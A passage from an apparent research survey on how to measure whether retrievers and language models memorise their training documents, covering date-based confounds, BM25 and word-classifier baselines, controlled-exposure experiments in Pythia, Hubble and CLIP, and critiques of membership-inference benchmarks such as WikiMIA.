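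The training method, TPOUR, may explain part of the very large apparent effect of drift in these figures, which seem to involve no memorised answers. TPOUR rewards a retriever for scoring documents from its own period above similar documents from another, so a TPOUR retriever for 2018 would rank 2023 documents low even if changes in language did not affect its performance.

Two other results suggest that this reward accounts for much of the gap. The 2021 retriever also did badly on older questions, scoring 24.4 on 2018 questions that included the date, against 43.9 for the 2018 retriever. Plain Contriever, which came out before 2023 and was not trained on dates, scored 40.0 on December 2023 questions without a date and 46.0 on those with one. The relevance labels favoured Contriever somewhat, because Kim and colleagues built them from its top ten results. They repeated the 2018 and 2021 tests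 with labels from other retrievers and found the same pattern.

They also blended the weights of the 2018 and 2021 retrievers in different proportions and tested the blends on the BEIR datasets. The pure 2018 retriever did best on MS MARCO, an older web-search dataset, while increasing the 2021 retriever's share improved results on TREC-COVID, which is about the pandemic. This is more natural evidence of drift because BEIR queries don't specify a year, but the datasets differ in subject as well as age.

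Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, try to identify documents that an encoder will handle badly before anyone has searched for them. Their method, GradNormIR, uses each document as if it were a query:

1. Blank out a random 2% of the document's internal representation.
2. Take the eight most similar documents as right answers, and close neighbours of each as wrong answers.
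3. Calculate the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, which gives the direction and strength of the change that this example calls for in the encoder's weights.
4. Flag the document if the gradient is larger than is typical for documents from Natural Questions, on which the encoder has already trained.

The method finds documents that are harder to retrieve. Averaged over ten BEIR datasets, an earlier BGE model ranked the relevant document in the top 100 for 73.5% of all query–document pairs, but for only 65.0% of pairs with a flagged document. For three other encoders, the difference was between four and five percentage points.

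It is unclear whether the flagged documents are hard because of drift. Ko and colleagues imitated a growing collection by adding the BEIR datasets in alphabetical order, so the subject changed but the dates played no role. They also did not run BM25, which might have retrieved the same documents poorly. If GradNormIR flagged more newer articles than older ones, memorisation could also explain the difference, because an encoder would presumably need less adjustment on documents it had memorised.

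### The number of relevant documents per query

Most queries in a test by date will have more older answers than newer ones. This does not directly affect recall, since finding three of nine answers and finding one of three both give a recall of 1/3. But it has a large effect on top-k accuracy, which measures only whether the retriever found at least one answer.

Suppose a query has nine older answers and one newer answer, and a dual encoder has a 0.3 chance of finding each one independently. Its accuracy, meaning its chance of finding at least one answer, is 0.96 on the older answers and 0.30 on the newer one. If BM25 has a 0.1 chance of finding each answer, its accuracy is 0.61 on the older answers and 0.10 on the newer one. The dual encoder's gap is then 0.15 larger than BM25's, even though there is no memorisation and no difference between the older and newer documents.

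Pandey and colleagues had to deal with this in MUSES, where removing the works that a researcher had cited before leaves fewer targets. Their correction keeps the rankings and the cases fixed. It then works out the score that would result from removing targets at random until the numbers match. For Hit@100, a case with n targets, of which h are in the top 100, has an expected score of

$$1-\binom{n-h}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}$$

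after random removal leaves m targets. A case with 20 targets and two in the top 100 counts as a certain hit. With ten targets left, the expected score is 0.76. Any fall beyond the expected one must come from which targets are missing, since their number is the same.

The table applies this to the step from CiteNext to CiteNew. Scores are percentages.

| Retriever | Expected after random removal | Actual score on CiteNew | Remaining fall in points | Remaining fall relative to expected |
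|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.85 | 29.71 | 2.14 | 6.7% |
| SPECTER2 | 35.23 | 32.28 | 2.95 | 8.4% |
| GritLM-7B | 38.51 | 35.52 | 2.99 | 7.8% |
| Personalized PageRank | 45.00 | 37.18 | 7.82 | 17.4% |

About half of BM25's original 4.25-point fall disappears. Both encoders now fall slightly more than BM25, whether the comparison uses points, ratios or odds. SPECTER2 was trained on citation links, so memorised links could explain its extra fall, but GritLM-7B, a general-purpose encoder, shows much the same pattern. A simpler explanation is that works a researcher has already cited are closer in meaning to that researcher's own papers, and this closeness would help an encoder more than it would help BM25, which matches words.

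The choice of queries can matter even more than the number of targets. Pandey and colleagues also scored the retrievers on works that the next paper describes building on. About 71% of SPECTER2's fall on this task came from dropping the cases that had no new targets, before any targets changed in the remaining cases. A test by date has the same problem if it averages scores for older answers over one set of queries and scores for newer answers over another, and using recall does not solve it.

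### The rest of the collection

A retriever's score also depends on the irrelevant documents in the collection. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BrowseComp-Plus* with 830 difficult questions written for AI agents that search the web. They expanded the collection from 100,195 documents to 9,771,311 by adding general educational web pages, and kept the queries and labelled documents the same. The paper describes the expanded collection as roughly ten times larger, but the counts give a factor of about 98.

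| Retriever | Recall@100, original collection | Recall@100, enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 47.7% | 37.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 43.6% | 30.7% |

Adding pages to the collection could only lower the embedding models' results. A dual encoder scores each document using only the query and that document, so the original documents keep their order and new ones can only push them down. Some of the added pages may have been relevant but counted as wrong because they had no labels. Missing labels probably do not explain the whole drop, because an agent that used Qwen3-Embedding-8B also gave fewer correct answers with the enlarged collection (7.1%, down from 10.4%).

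Adding documents can change the order in which BM25 ranks the original ones, because its word weights come from the whole collection. Chen and colleagues think that the larger collection improved the IDF estimates. They had built much of the original collection by searching Google for parts of the questions, so words from the questions were unusually common in it. Suppose a distinctive word occurs in 1,000 of the original documents and 1,000 of the added ones. Its IDF rises from 4.6 to 8.5. The IDF of a word that occurs in a tenth of the documents in each set stays at 2.2, so the distinctive word now counts almost four times as much as the common one instead of about twice as much. The average document length must also have changed, which would alter BM25's length adjustment.

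A researcher who mistook the two collections for an earlier and a later period would see Qwen3-Embedding-8B lose 10.1 points and BM25 gain 3.3. The difference-in-differences would be 13.4 points, even though both collections had the same relevant documents and the encoder had memorised the same amount about them.

BM25 gains little from a larger collection if the new documents resemble the old ones, because each word still occurs in about the same share of documents and the IDF values hardly change. The European Court of Human Rights collection grew by adding more judgments of the same kind, so BM25 probably had little to gain. In the LangChain study, the reorganised documentation may also have shifted the word weights.

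The problem arises when a study compares scores from two versions of a collection. Malaviya and colleagues ranked older and newer articles together in one collection, so the same IDF values and competing documents applied to both groups.

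## Experiments that control what the model is trained on

A document's date is only a proxy for whether the model was trained on it, and length, prominence and vocabulary all vary with date. A researcher who builds the training data can control this directly, for example by picking 1,000 Wikipedia articles, adding a random 500 to the pre-training corpus and leaving out the rest. Random assignment balances age, length, prominence and vocabulary across the two groups on average, so the difference in recall between them estimates memorisation without the need for BM25.

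Chance can still hide a small effect. With 1,000 articles, one query per article and recall near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the experiment could detect an effect of 0.08 but not one of 0.02. The cost of pre-training is a larger obstacle. The retrieval experiments below control exposure only in later training, while experiments on language models have controlled it during pre-training.

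### Further training on a benchmark's own documents

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) includes seven sets of queries from the StackExchange forums. Each query is a user's post, and the relevant documents are passages from web pages that a well-rated answer links to. Su, Yen and colleagues trained GritLM-7B further on the benchmark's own material to test whether leaked documents would inflate scores.

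The experiments trained GritLM to predict the text of the documents, both relevant and irrelevant, in chunks of 2,048 tokens. They also trained it to match forum posts with their answers, using 3,200 pairs (1,538 for Sustainable Living). The training never paired a query with its relevant documents. It ran for ten epochs (passes through the data), with a test after each. The scores are nDCG@10, out of 100.

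| Subject | Original GritLM | After ten epochs | Lowest and highest over the ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 25.0 | 21.1 | 18.7–24.3 |
| Earth science | 32.8 | 25.5 | 23.6–29.0 |
| Economics | 19.0 | 18.8 | 13.5–20.0 |
| Psychology | 19.9 | 30.7 | 19.3–30.7 |
| Robotics | 17.3 | 12.7 | 9.6–14.6 |
| Stack Overflow | 11.6 | 12.1 | 8.5–14.3 |
| Sustainable living | 18.0 | 21.9 | 16.5–22.4 |
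| Average | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.1–21.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that BRIGHT is robust to leakage from pre-training. The unchanged average shows that this kind of leak would not have improved GritLM's overall result, but it is much weaker evidence that GritLM memorised nothing useful.

Psychology accounts for most of the stability. The average of the other six subjects fell from 20.6 to 18.7. Biology, earth science and robotics were below their starting scores after every epoch, while psychology was above its starting score after nine of the ten. Further training on a narrow set of data can damage a retriever's general ability, and exposure to the documents may have made up for some of the damage. To separate these two effects, the study would have needed another copy of GritLM, trained for just as long on similar documents from outside the benchmark, but it had no such control. If that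 copy's score had dropped to 17, exposure would have been worth about 3.4 points.

The experiment also trained the model on relevant and irrelevant documents together. If training on a document raises its score for related queries, the scores of competing documents rise too, and the ranking may hardly change. In a test by date, only the older documents can have this advantage. The BRIGHT experiment could therefore find no effect even if memorisation would produce a clear gap between exposed and unexposed documents in the same collection.

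The number of documents GritLM trained on is uncertain. Su and colleagues sampled up to 3,200 chunks. If that limit applied to each subject, the average document lengths imply that training covered all of psychology and biology, about 41% of earth science and 9% of Stack Overflow. Coverage would then not explain the results, which rose for psychology but fell for biology. If the limit applied to all subjects together, training covered only about 5% of the text. The original GritLM is also not a clean baseline, because its underlying language model had probably already been trained on many of these web pages.

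Finally, the scores are noisy. Psychology has 101 queries, and its score went from 28.1 to 19.3 to 25.2 over the first three epochs. An effect of one or two points would be undetectable in a single run. The psychology gain looks too large and persistent to be only noise, but it could come from the post–answer pairs rather than the documents.

### Leaked queries in fine-tuning

Test queries can also leak into the fine-tuning data. In *How Train–Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) looked for near-duplicates of test queries in MS MARCO and ORCAS, two web-search datasets with more than ten million queries in total. After human annotators checked the matches, 172 (69%) of the 250 queries in Robust04, a standard test on news articles, had a near-duplicate in these datasets.

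To measure the effect, Fröbe and colleagues built three versions of the fine-tuning data. The first had no leaked queries, the second included near-duplicates of test queries with their MS MARCO documents, and the third included real test queries with documents from the test collection. They kept the number of leaked examples fixed and varied the total from 1,000 to 128,000. They trained each of five rerankers five times on each version, with different random seeds, and had them reorder BM25's first 100 results. MonoT5 was the most effective of the five. Its nDCG@10 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

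| Test set | No leak | Near-duplicate queries | Real test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| Common Core 2017 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Common Core 2018 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |

Leakage usually helped monoT5 a little, but most differences across the five rerankers were not statistically significant. The benefit shrank as the leaked examples became a smaller part of the training data.

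Training on real Robust04 queries raised monoT5's average score for the leaked relevant documents from −2.37 to −1.70, where higher means more relevant. But their average rank barely changed, from 45.37 to 45.28, presumably because the scores of competing documents also rose. The gap in rank between leaked relevant and leaked irrelevant documents grew by 3.4 places, mostly because the irrelevant documents moved down. Fröbe and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens but has little impact.

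This exposure was more direct than anything in pre-training, because the model trained on the query and the right answer together. If such training hardly changes a document's rank, one pass over the document's plain text seems unlikely to change it much. But a reranker may rely less on memory than a dual encoder, because it receives the query and document together.

Fine-tuning can also create an age gap when the model has memorised no documents. Fröbe and colleagues recall that MS MARCO's second version came from a crawl three years after the first. Some models preferred older documents because their fine-tuning had presented old documents as relevant and newer ones as irrelevant. In a test by date, this preference would look like memorisation, as would a learned relevance prior.

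### Retrieval knowledge before and after fine-tuning

*Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* controlled training differently, by using a linear probe to compare the same network before and after fine-tuning. The researchers froze each network, took its vectors for a query and two to five passages, and trained one simple layer to pick the relevant passage. If the probe does as well with the vectors from before fine-tuning as with those from after it, the pre-trained network must already have contained the information needed to pick the passage.

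Fine-tuning BERT by the DPR method changed the probe's accuracy little. The probe picked the right passage 50–60% of the time with the original network, and its accuracy was comparable after fine-tuning. Contriever, which also starts from BERT, stayed close to its starting network, but fine-tuning improved accuracy by 18–22% in the deeper layers of RepLLaMA, a retriever built on the generative model Llama 2. Fine-tuning also increased activity in DPR's intermediate layers by 32–41% but reduced it in Contriever and RepLLaMA.

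The claim that retrieval knowledge comes from pre-training is therefore better supported for BERT-based retrievers than for those built on generative models, which include many of the largest current retrievers. The study did not test T5, on which the QUEST retriever is built. Contriever may be the closest comparison, since both retrievers average their outputs over all tokens, but T5 was pre-trained differently.

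Even for BERT, the probe cannot distinguish general language ability from memory of particular passages. BERT's pre-training data included Wikipedia, which also supplied the passages for Natural Questions, one of the study's two datasets. BERT might have been just as accurate on those passages without training on Wikipedia. The researchers note that they did not check how reliable probes are for studying retrievers.

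### Déjà vu tests on CLIP

The clearest evidence that dual encoders memorise comes from work on images and captions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that CLIP has no decoder, so researchers can't prompt it to reproduce its training data. The same is true of a text retriever that outputs only vectors. With both, researchers have to look for traces of training examples in the vectors.

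*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) introduced a memorisation test for image encoders trained without labels. The test checks whether an encoder's vector for the background of a training image reveals the foreground object. An encoder can also reveal the object through general correlations, since a snowy slope makes a skier likely in any photograph. The test therefore compares two encoders trained on separate halves of the data. If the encoder trained on a set of images reveals the correct object for 60% of them, and the other encoder does so for 45%, the test attributes the 15-point difference to memorisation. In the paper's experiments, larger networks memorised more.

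Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted this to CLIP. They took the caption of a training image and found the pictures in a public collection whose vectors were closest to the caption's. Then they checked whether those pictures contained objects from the original image, including ones the caption did not mention. They repeated the test with a reference model that had not trained on that image and caption, and used the gap between the two models' results to measure memorisation. They found that CLIP models retain information about individual objects beyond what the caption or general correlations could supply.

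Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, proposed a measure that works directly on the vectors. For an image I with caption T, it compares model f, which trained on the pair, with model g, which did not:

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T)$$

Here A is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus the average similarity of the image to unrelated captions and of the caption to unrelated images. Training a new pair of models for every example would take too much compute, so Wang and colleagues divided the data into four groups. They trained both models on one group, only f on another, only g on a third, and neither on the last.

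The 5,000 pairs that only model f had trained on had an average memorisation score of 0.438, which rose to 0.457 with a larger image encoder. Pairs that both models had trained on scored about the same as pairs that neither had, and pairs that only model g had trained on had negative scores. A sound measure of memorisation should produce this pattern. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions of 500 pairs, those pairs scored 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the rest. A model cannot predict a wrong caption from general knowledge, so it has to memorise it. By the same logic, a retriever should memorise the wrong relevance labels in its fine-tuning data most strongly.

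CLIP is trained on matching pairs, so its training resembles a retriever's fine-tuning rather than its pre-training. The results are therefore evidence that a dual encoder can memorise pairs, but not that it benefits from text it was trained on without a query. The main experiments also made 100 passes over a small dataset, although the model memorised the same kinds of pair most in a run with no repeats. Higher similarity also does not measure how much recall improves.

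Training a second model is not always possible. To test finished models, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replaced the second model with simple estimates of how well the visible part of an example predicts the hidden part. They found that openly released models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

### Training order in Pythia

For language models, Lesci and colleagues found a way to estimate memorisation from a single training run. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text and published the order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. If a text comes up at step 50,000, the checkpoint from step 51,000 has been trained on it but the one from step 49,000 has not.

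The estimate is a difference-in-differences. Let g be the step at which the model trained on a batch of texts, and c a later checkpoint. Then

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

where Ȳ(g) is the average log-likelihood of the batch (how probable the model finds its texts) and Ȳ(∞) is the same average for texts that the model never trains on. If the batch improves by 12 units and the unseen texts by 9, memorisation is 3. The remaining 9 units reflect general improvement.

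As with BM25, the method assumes that the two gaps would have changed equally without exposure. This assumption is far safer here because shuffling makes the batch and the unseen texts alike, and both sets of scores come from the same model. The scores also start at about the same level, so the choice of scale matters little.

Lesci and colleagues followed about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 unseen ones through the first 95,000 steps of training. Models memorised every batch to some degree straight after training on it, and more strongly early in training, when each update changes the weights more. The memorisation then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 further steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, many batches showed no statistically clear memorisation, and the last batches showed the most.

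Larger models memorised more text and retained it for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern for the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model. These results are averages over batches from a corpus without duplicates, so they describe a typical text that the model has seen once and could hide a few texts that it remembers well.

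### Texts inserted a set number of times

Pythia's researchers trained on texts in random order but did not control the number of copies of each text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues controlled both in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, in two versions. The standard version was trained only on the web text. For the other, they added book passages, short biographies, test questions and other texts, inserting each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. Before training, they removed any web documents that matched the inserted texts.

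Some of the inserted passages came from Wikipedia articles about events after the web corpus was collected. These new articles can be randomly assigned to appear in the training data 16 times or not at all, which breaks the link between an article's date and its presence in the training data that is a problem for the QUEST test.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies. One way to see this is membership inference, which here uses the model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in training. The score is the chance that a random inserted passage looks more familiar to the model than a random one that was left out, so 0.5 is guesswork. For little-known books and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the results were:

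| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference score | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the corpus was larger, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) also found that repeated text was easier to extract. In OLMo 3, it extracted sequences that occurred once in the training data in 0.2% of attempts, those that occurred two to nine times in 0.9%, and more frequent ones in 2.8%. Hubble is better evidence that repetition itself is the cause, because the OLMo 3 counts were not assigned at random and frequent text is often formulaic and easy to predict.

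Wei and colleagues also tested whether timing affects memorisation. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that received the same texts throughout. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found the same tendency in OLMo-2 13B. Text from the final "cooldown" phase was much easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times. Developers choose cooldown text deliberately, so it may differ from earlier text in other ways, but Hubble's random insertions showed the same tendency.

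Hubble's test questions are the part most relevant to retrieval, because they show that a model can memorise a text without being able to use it elsewhere. Models that had memorised test items did not reliably improve on other items of the same task. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, they did worse on slightly altered versions of memorised items than on wholly new ones. When a test used a different format from the inserted items, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of inserted copies rose. A search query also differs in format from the document, so a network might be able to continue an article word for word and still not give it a vector that better matches a query about novels set in Iceland.

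### Giving a model documents it has already trained on

If a language model had fully absorbed a document, showing it the document again would add nothing. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on questions with five retrieved passages as context. The passages came either from the model's own training data or from a part of the same corpus that it had never trained on.

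In the models with 728 million parameters or more, passages from the training data lowered the perplexity of the correct answer 72–92% as much as unseen passages did. Most of what a passage contributed to an answer was therefore not available from the weights alone, even after the model had trained on that passage.

The extra benefit of unseen passages was largest for lightly trained models and fell close to zero as training text per parameter increased. Heavily trained models have more opportunity to memorise, but each document is a smaller part of their corpus, as in Hubble's larger runs, and they have probably learned many of an unseen document's facts from other sources.

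The experiment tests the model that writes the answer. Singh and colleagues used the same existing embedding model as the retriever in both conditions and did not retrain it, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on whether exposure to a document helps a retriever find it. It does suggest that a model retains little of a document's particular content after one exposure, and a retriever built on such a model would have little memorised content to use.

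### What should carry over to dual encoders

Repetition, timing and model size affect memorisation in language models, and most retrievers start as language models. If memorisation raises recall, the gap in recall between exposed and unexposed documents should be larger where these factors increase memorisation.

If a retrieval model has memorised its pre-training documents, articles with many copies in the corpus should gain the most. Raffel and colleagues kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurred in C4, so T5 should have memorised less of Wikipedia's wording than a model trained on unfiltered web text. T5 could still have seen the same fact many times, because many pages can state it in different words. Counting copies would not be enough to show that repetition causes the gain, since websites copy articles on famous subjects more often and those articles may be easier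 to find anyway. No experiment has inserted documents a set number of times in a dual encoder's pre-training and then measured recall after fine-tuning.

Timing here means when a document appears in training, not the document's date. In a shuffled corpus, an article from 2005 is as likely as one from 2018 to come near the end, so stronger memory for documents seen late in training would not by itself favour newer articles within the exposed group. Training order would matter if developers saved certain sources, such as encyclopedias, for the final phase. Fine-tuning may also weaken memories from pre-training, as further training did in Pythia and Hubble. If so, longer fine-tuning should narrow the gap between exposed and unexposed documents. Nobody has tested this in a dual encoder either.

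Wang and colleagues found slightly more memorisation in a larger CLIP model, but they measured it by the similarity of image-text pairs, not by recall on documents. No one has tested whether a larger text encoder gains more recall on the documents in its pre-training corpus.

The pre-training task may also affect memorisation. Most of the language models above learned to predict the next token, whereas T5 learned to fill in blanks. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of the task by training two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, one left to right and the other partly on filling in missing middles. Comparing dual encoders built from such a pair would show whether the task affects what a retriever memorises.

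The least certain assumption is that memorising text improves retrieval. GritLM's average score did not rise after it was trained on BRIGHT's documents up to ten times at the end of its training, although a language model should memorise well under those conditions. The question remains open because there was no control run and the model was also trained on all the competing documents, but the result gives no reason to expect a large effect.

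## Tests on language models that rely on a training cutoff date

Publishers want to use membership inference in copyright disputes to show that a model trained on their texts, and researchers want to use it to check whether a model has already trained on a benchmark they plan to give it. Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers who needed texts known to be in or out of that data used dates to identify them, as in the QUEST test. The early studies had no equivalent of BM25.

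### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest membership score is the model's loss on a text. The loss is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. A low loss suggests the model trained on the text, but it could also mean the text is easy to predict.

Min-K% tries to correct for this by averaging only over the k% of tokens that the model finds least likely:

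$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i\in E}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where E is the set of those tokens and k is often 20. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.9 and two, a surname and a year, with 0.01. If training on the text raises those two to 0.05, the loss falls from 1.01 to 0.68, while Min-K% falls from 4.61 to 3.00. The easy tokens no longer dilute the signal. But names and numbers are also the tokens on which Lazaridou and colleagues found that older models did worst in newer text, so Min-K% concentrates on the words most affected by temporal drift.

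Other scores adjust for difficulty differently. The zlib score divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and a reference-based score subtracts a second model's loss.

Texts from the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Studies usually report results as an AUC, the measure used for Hubble above, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Some instead report the share of members found at a threshold that wrongly flags a small share of non-members, such as 5%.

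### WikiMIA

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% and WikiMIA, a dataset for testing it. The members are excerpts from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017, and the non-members are excerpts from event pages written after the start of 2023. The dataset therefore works for any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates. The paper lists certainty about the non-members as an advantage, because the events they describe happened after the models were trained.

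Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and later methods did better. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, counts at least ten new methods that their developers tested on WikiMIA or similarly built datasets.

Using dates makes it certain that the non-members were not in the training data, but a gap of six years makes the two groups very different in subject and vocabulary. Pages about events also nearly always give a date.

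### The same scores without a gap in dates

Measuring how much of this success came from dates requires members and non-members from the same period. The Pile, a public training corpus, provides both because its developers set aside part of the text at random, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five scores on this random split, then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives four of the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

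| Score | Non-members from the random split | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Reference-based | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Both columns use the same model and the same source of members, so nearly all of the apparent success comes from the choice of non-members. Pythia may still have memorised some of its training data despite the low scores on the random split. Duan and colleagues suggest that these scores are low because one pass over a huge corpus leaves little trace of any text, and because the non-members share many phrases with the training data.

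The last row suggests that using a second encoder as a control can increase the effect of drift instead of cancelling it if the second encoder has a later cutoff. The reference model, StableLM, had trained on newer data than Pythia, including a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. It could not have trained on articles from August 2023, but its training data probably contained more about their subjects. Subtracting its loss from Pythia's would then make the new articles look especially unfamiliar to Pythia. Duan and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for the high AUC of 0.796.

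A Min-K% threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the new articles wrongly flagged 24.3% of the non-members from the random split. Anyone who set a threshold using recent articles would therefore greatly underestimate how often they would falsely accuse a developer.

Duan and colleagues also measured what share of a text's seven-word sequences occur in the training data. For arXiv papers, the average was 39.3% for ordinary non-members, 22.7% for papers from August 2020, just after the corpus ended, and 20.5% for papers from June 2023. They attribute the drop to the passage of time, but nearly all of it appears in the first month, and language can't have changed that much in a month. One possible reason is that the ordinary non-members span many years, so later papers in the corpus can repeat their phrases, whereas the August 2020 papers came too late for that. The researchers also downloaded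 the new papers by a different route, which they believe made no difference.

Between the August 2020 papers and the June 2023 papers, overlap fell by only 2.2 points while the AUC rose from 0.723 to 0.795, so the drop in overlap does not fully explain the rise. Duan and colleagues think new research topics, dates and references probably contributed.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran a more direct check. They kept WikiMIA's newer pages but replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out data. Pythia had trained on neither group, so a valid membership test should have scored 0.5. Min-K% scored 0.7, about the same as on the original WikiMIA. Memorisation of the tested pages cannot explain how Min-K% separated the two groups. The date may not fully explain it either, because the original older pages were about events, while their replacements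 could be about any subject.

### Model-free baselines

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a simpler check that uses no language model. A program extracts every date from a WikiMIA excerpt and labels the excerpt a member if the latest date is before 2023. It identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published method, which uses a language model's probabilities, identified 43.2%. A classifier that used all the words in the excerpt identified 94.7%.

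Meeus and colleagues ran a similar test on several datasets. They counted the words in each text, trained a random forest (a set of simple decision trees) on 80% of the texts, and tested it on the rest. The table compares its AUC with the best AUC reported for a method that used a language model.

| Dataset | Best reported method | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
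| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the published methods, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both groups and most of those methods were not. It also doesn't prove that the published methods detect only dates. But when word counts can separate the groups this well, a high AUC is not evidence that the language model has memorised anything.

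The Gutenberg result shows that matching members and non-members on one variable can leave other differences between them. The group that built the dataset had chosen members and non-members with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. The classifier still separated them, mainly because the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its files had changed over the years. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. Books that went online later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

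Neither BM25 nor the word classifier, a model-free baseline, can have memorised a document. The word classifier is trained to find any difference between the groups, including ones that do not affect the language model's score. BM25 performs the same task as the dual encoder, so it responds only to differences that affect word-based search and could miss a confound that a classifier would easily find.

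A word classifier would almost certainly separate the older and newer articles in QUEST, if only because newer ones mention more recent years. That would not by itself invalidate the retrieval test, because a year in the text matters only if it changes the article's rank for a query. For the same reason, one can't subtract the classifier's AUC from a retriever's recall gap, as one might subtract BM25's gap. The classifier is more useful as a check on matching. If it can't separate the groups after matching, large differences in vocabulary are unlikely to remain, although a better classifier might still find subtle ones.

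Despite these criticisms, *Gap-K%* (2026) and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still use WikiMIA to evaluate new methods, though they also use MIMIR, a dataset that Duan and colleagues made from the Pile's random split. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, Meeus and colleagues tested five recent scores that had supposedly outperformed the older ones. All five had AUCs between 0.468 and 0.511.

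### Sampling just either side of the cutoff

If a long time gap between the groups is the problem, one fix is to shorten it. Economists use regression discontinuity to study rules with a threshold, such as a welfare payment for people below a certain income. People just above and just below the threshold should be similar apart from the payment. Meeus and colleagues applied this idea to OpenLLaMA, a model whose public training data end in February 2023. They used arXiv papers from that month as members and papers from March as non-members.

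The word classifier's AUC fell to 0.534, compared with 0.69 on the earlier arXiv dataset. Without the large confound, membership scores were also close to chance.

Vocabulary can drift even within a month. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". In March, GPT-4 came out and a large computer-vision conference had its deadline. A list of telltale words identified 2.7% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best membership score.

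Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise several other objections:

- The result applies only to documents from around the cutoff. An error rate measured on papers from March 2023 may be wrong for a paper from 2015.
- The stated cutoff may be inaccurate. Developers sometimes update a model without changing the date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data are newer than the official cutoff.
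- A cutoff gives the date of the newest data, but a developer may have collected a particular source much earlier. If the copy of arXiv dates from 2022, none of the supposed members from February 2023 were in the training data.
- Documents from just before the cutoff have had little time to spread across the web, so the corpus probably contains fewer copies of them and the model is less likely to have memorised them.

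The uncertainty about dates matters little for the OpenLLaMA experiment, where the training data are known, but it is serious for a model such as GPT-4. Even with perfect records, a comparison around the cutoff measures memorisation of recent documents. The effect could be larger for an article that other sites have copied for ten years, so a null result around the cutoff would not rule out memorisation of older articles.

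*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) keeps the long gap between dates but compares texts on the same subject. Its dataset pairs the summary of a Wikipedia article as it stood at the end of 2016 with a version from 2024 or later. The two versions must differ by a minimum number of edits, and their lengths must be within 20% of each other.

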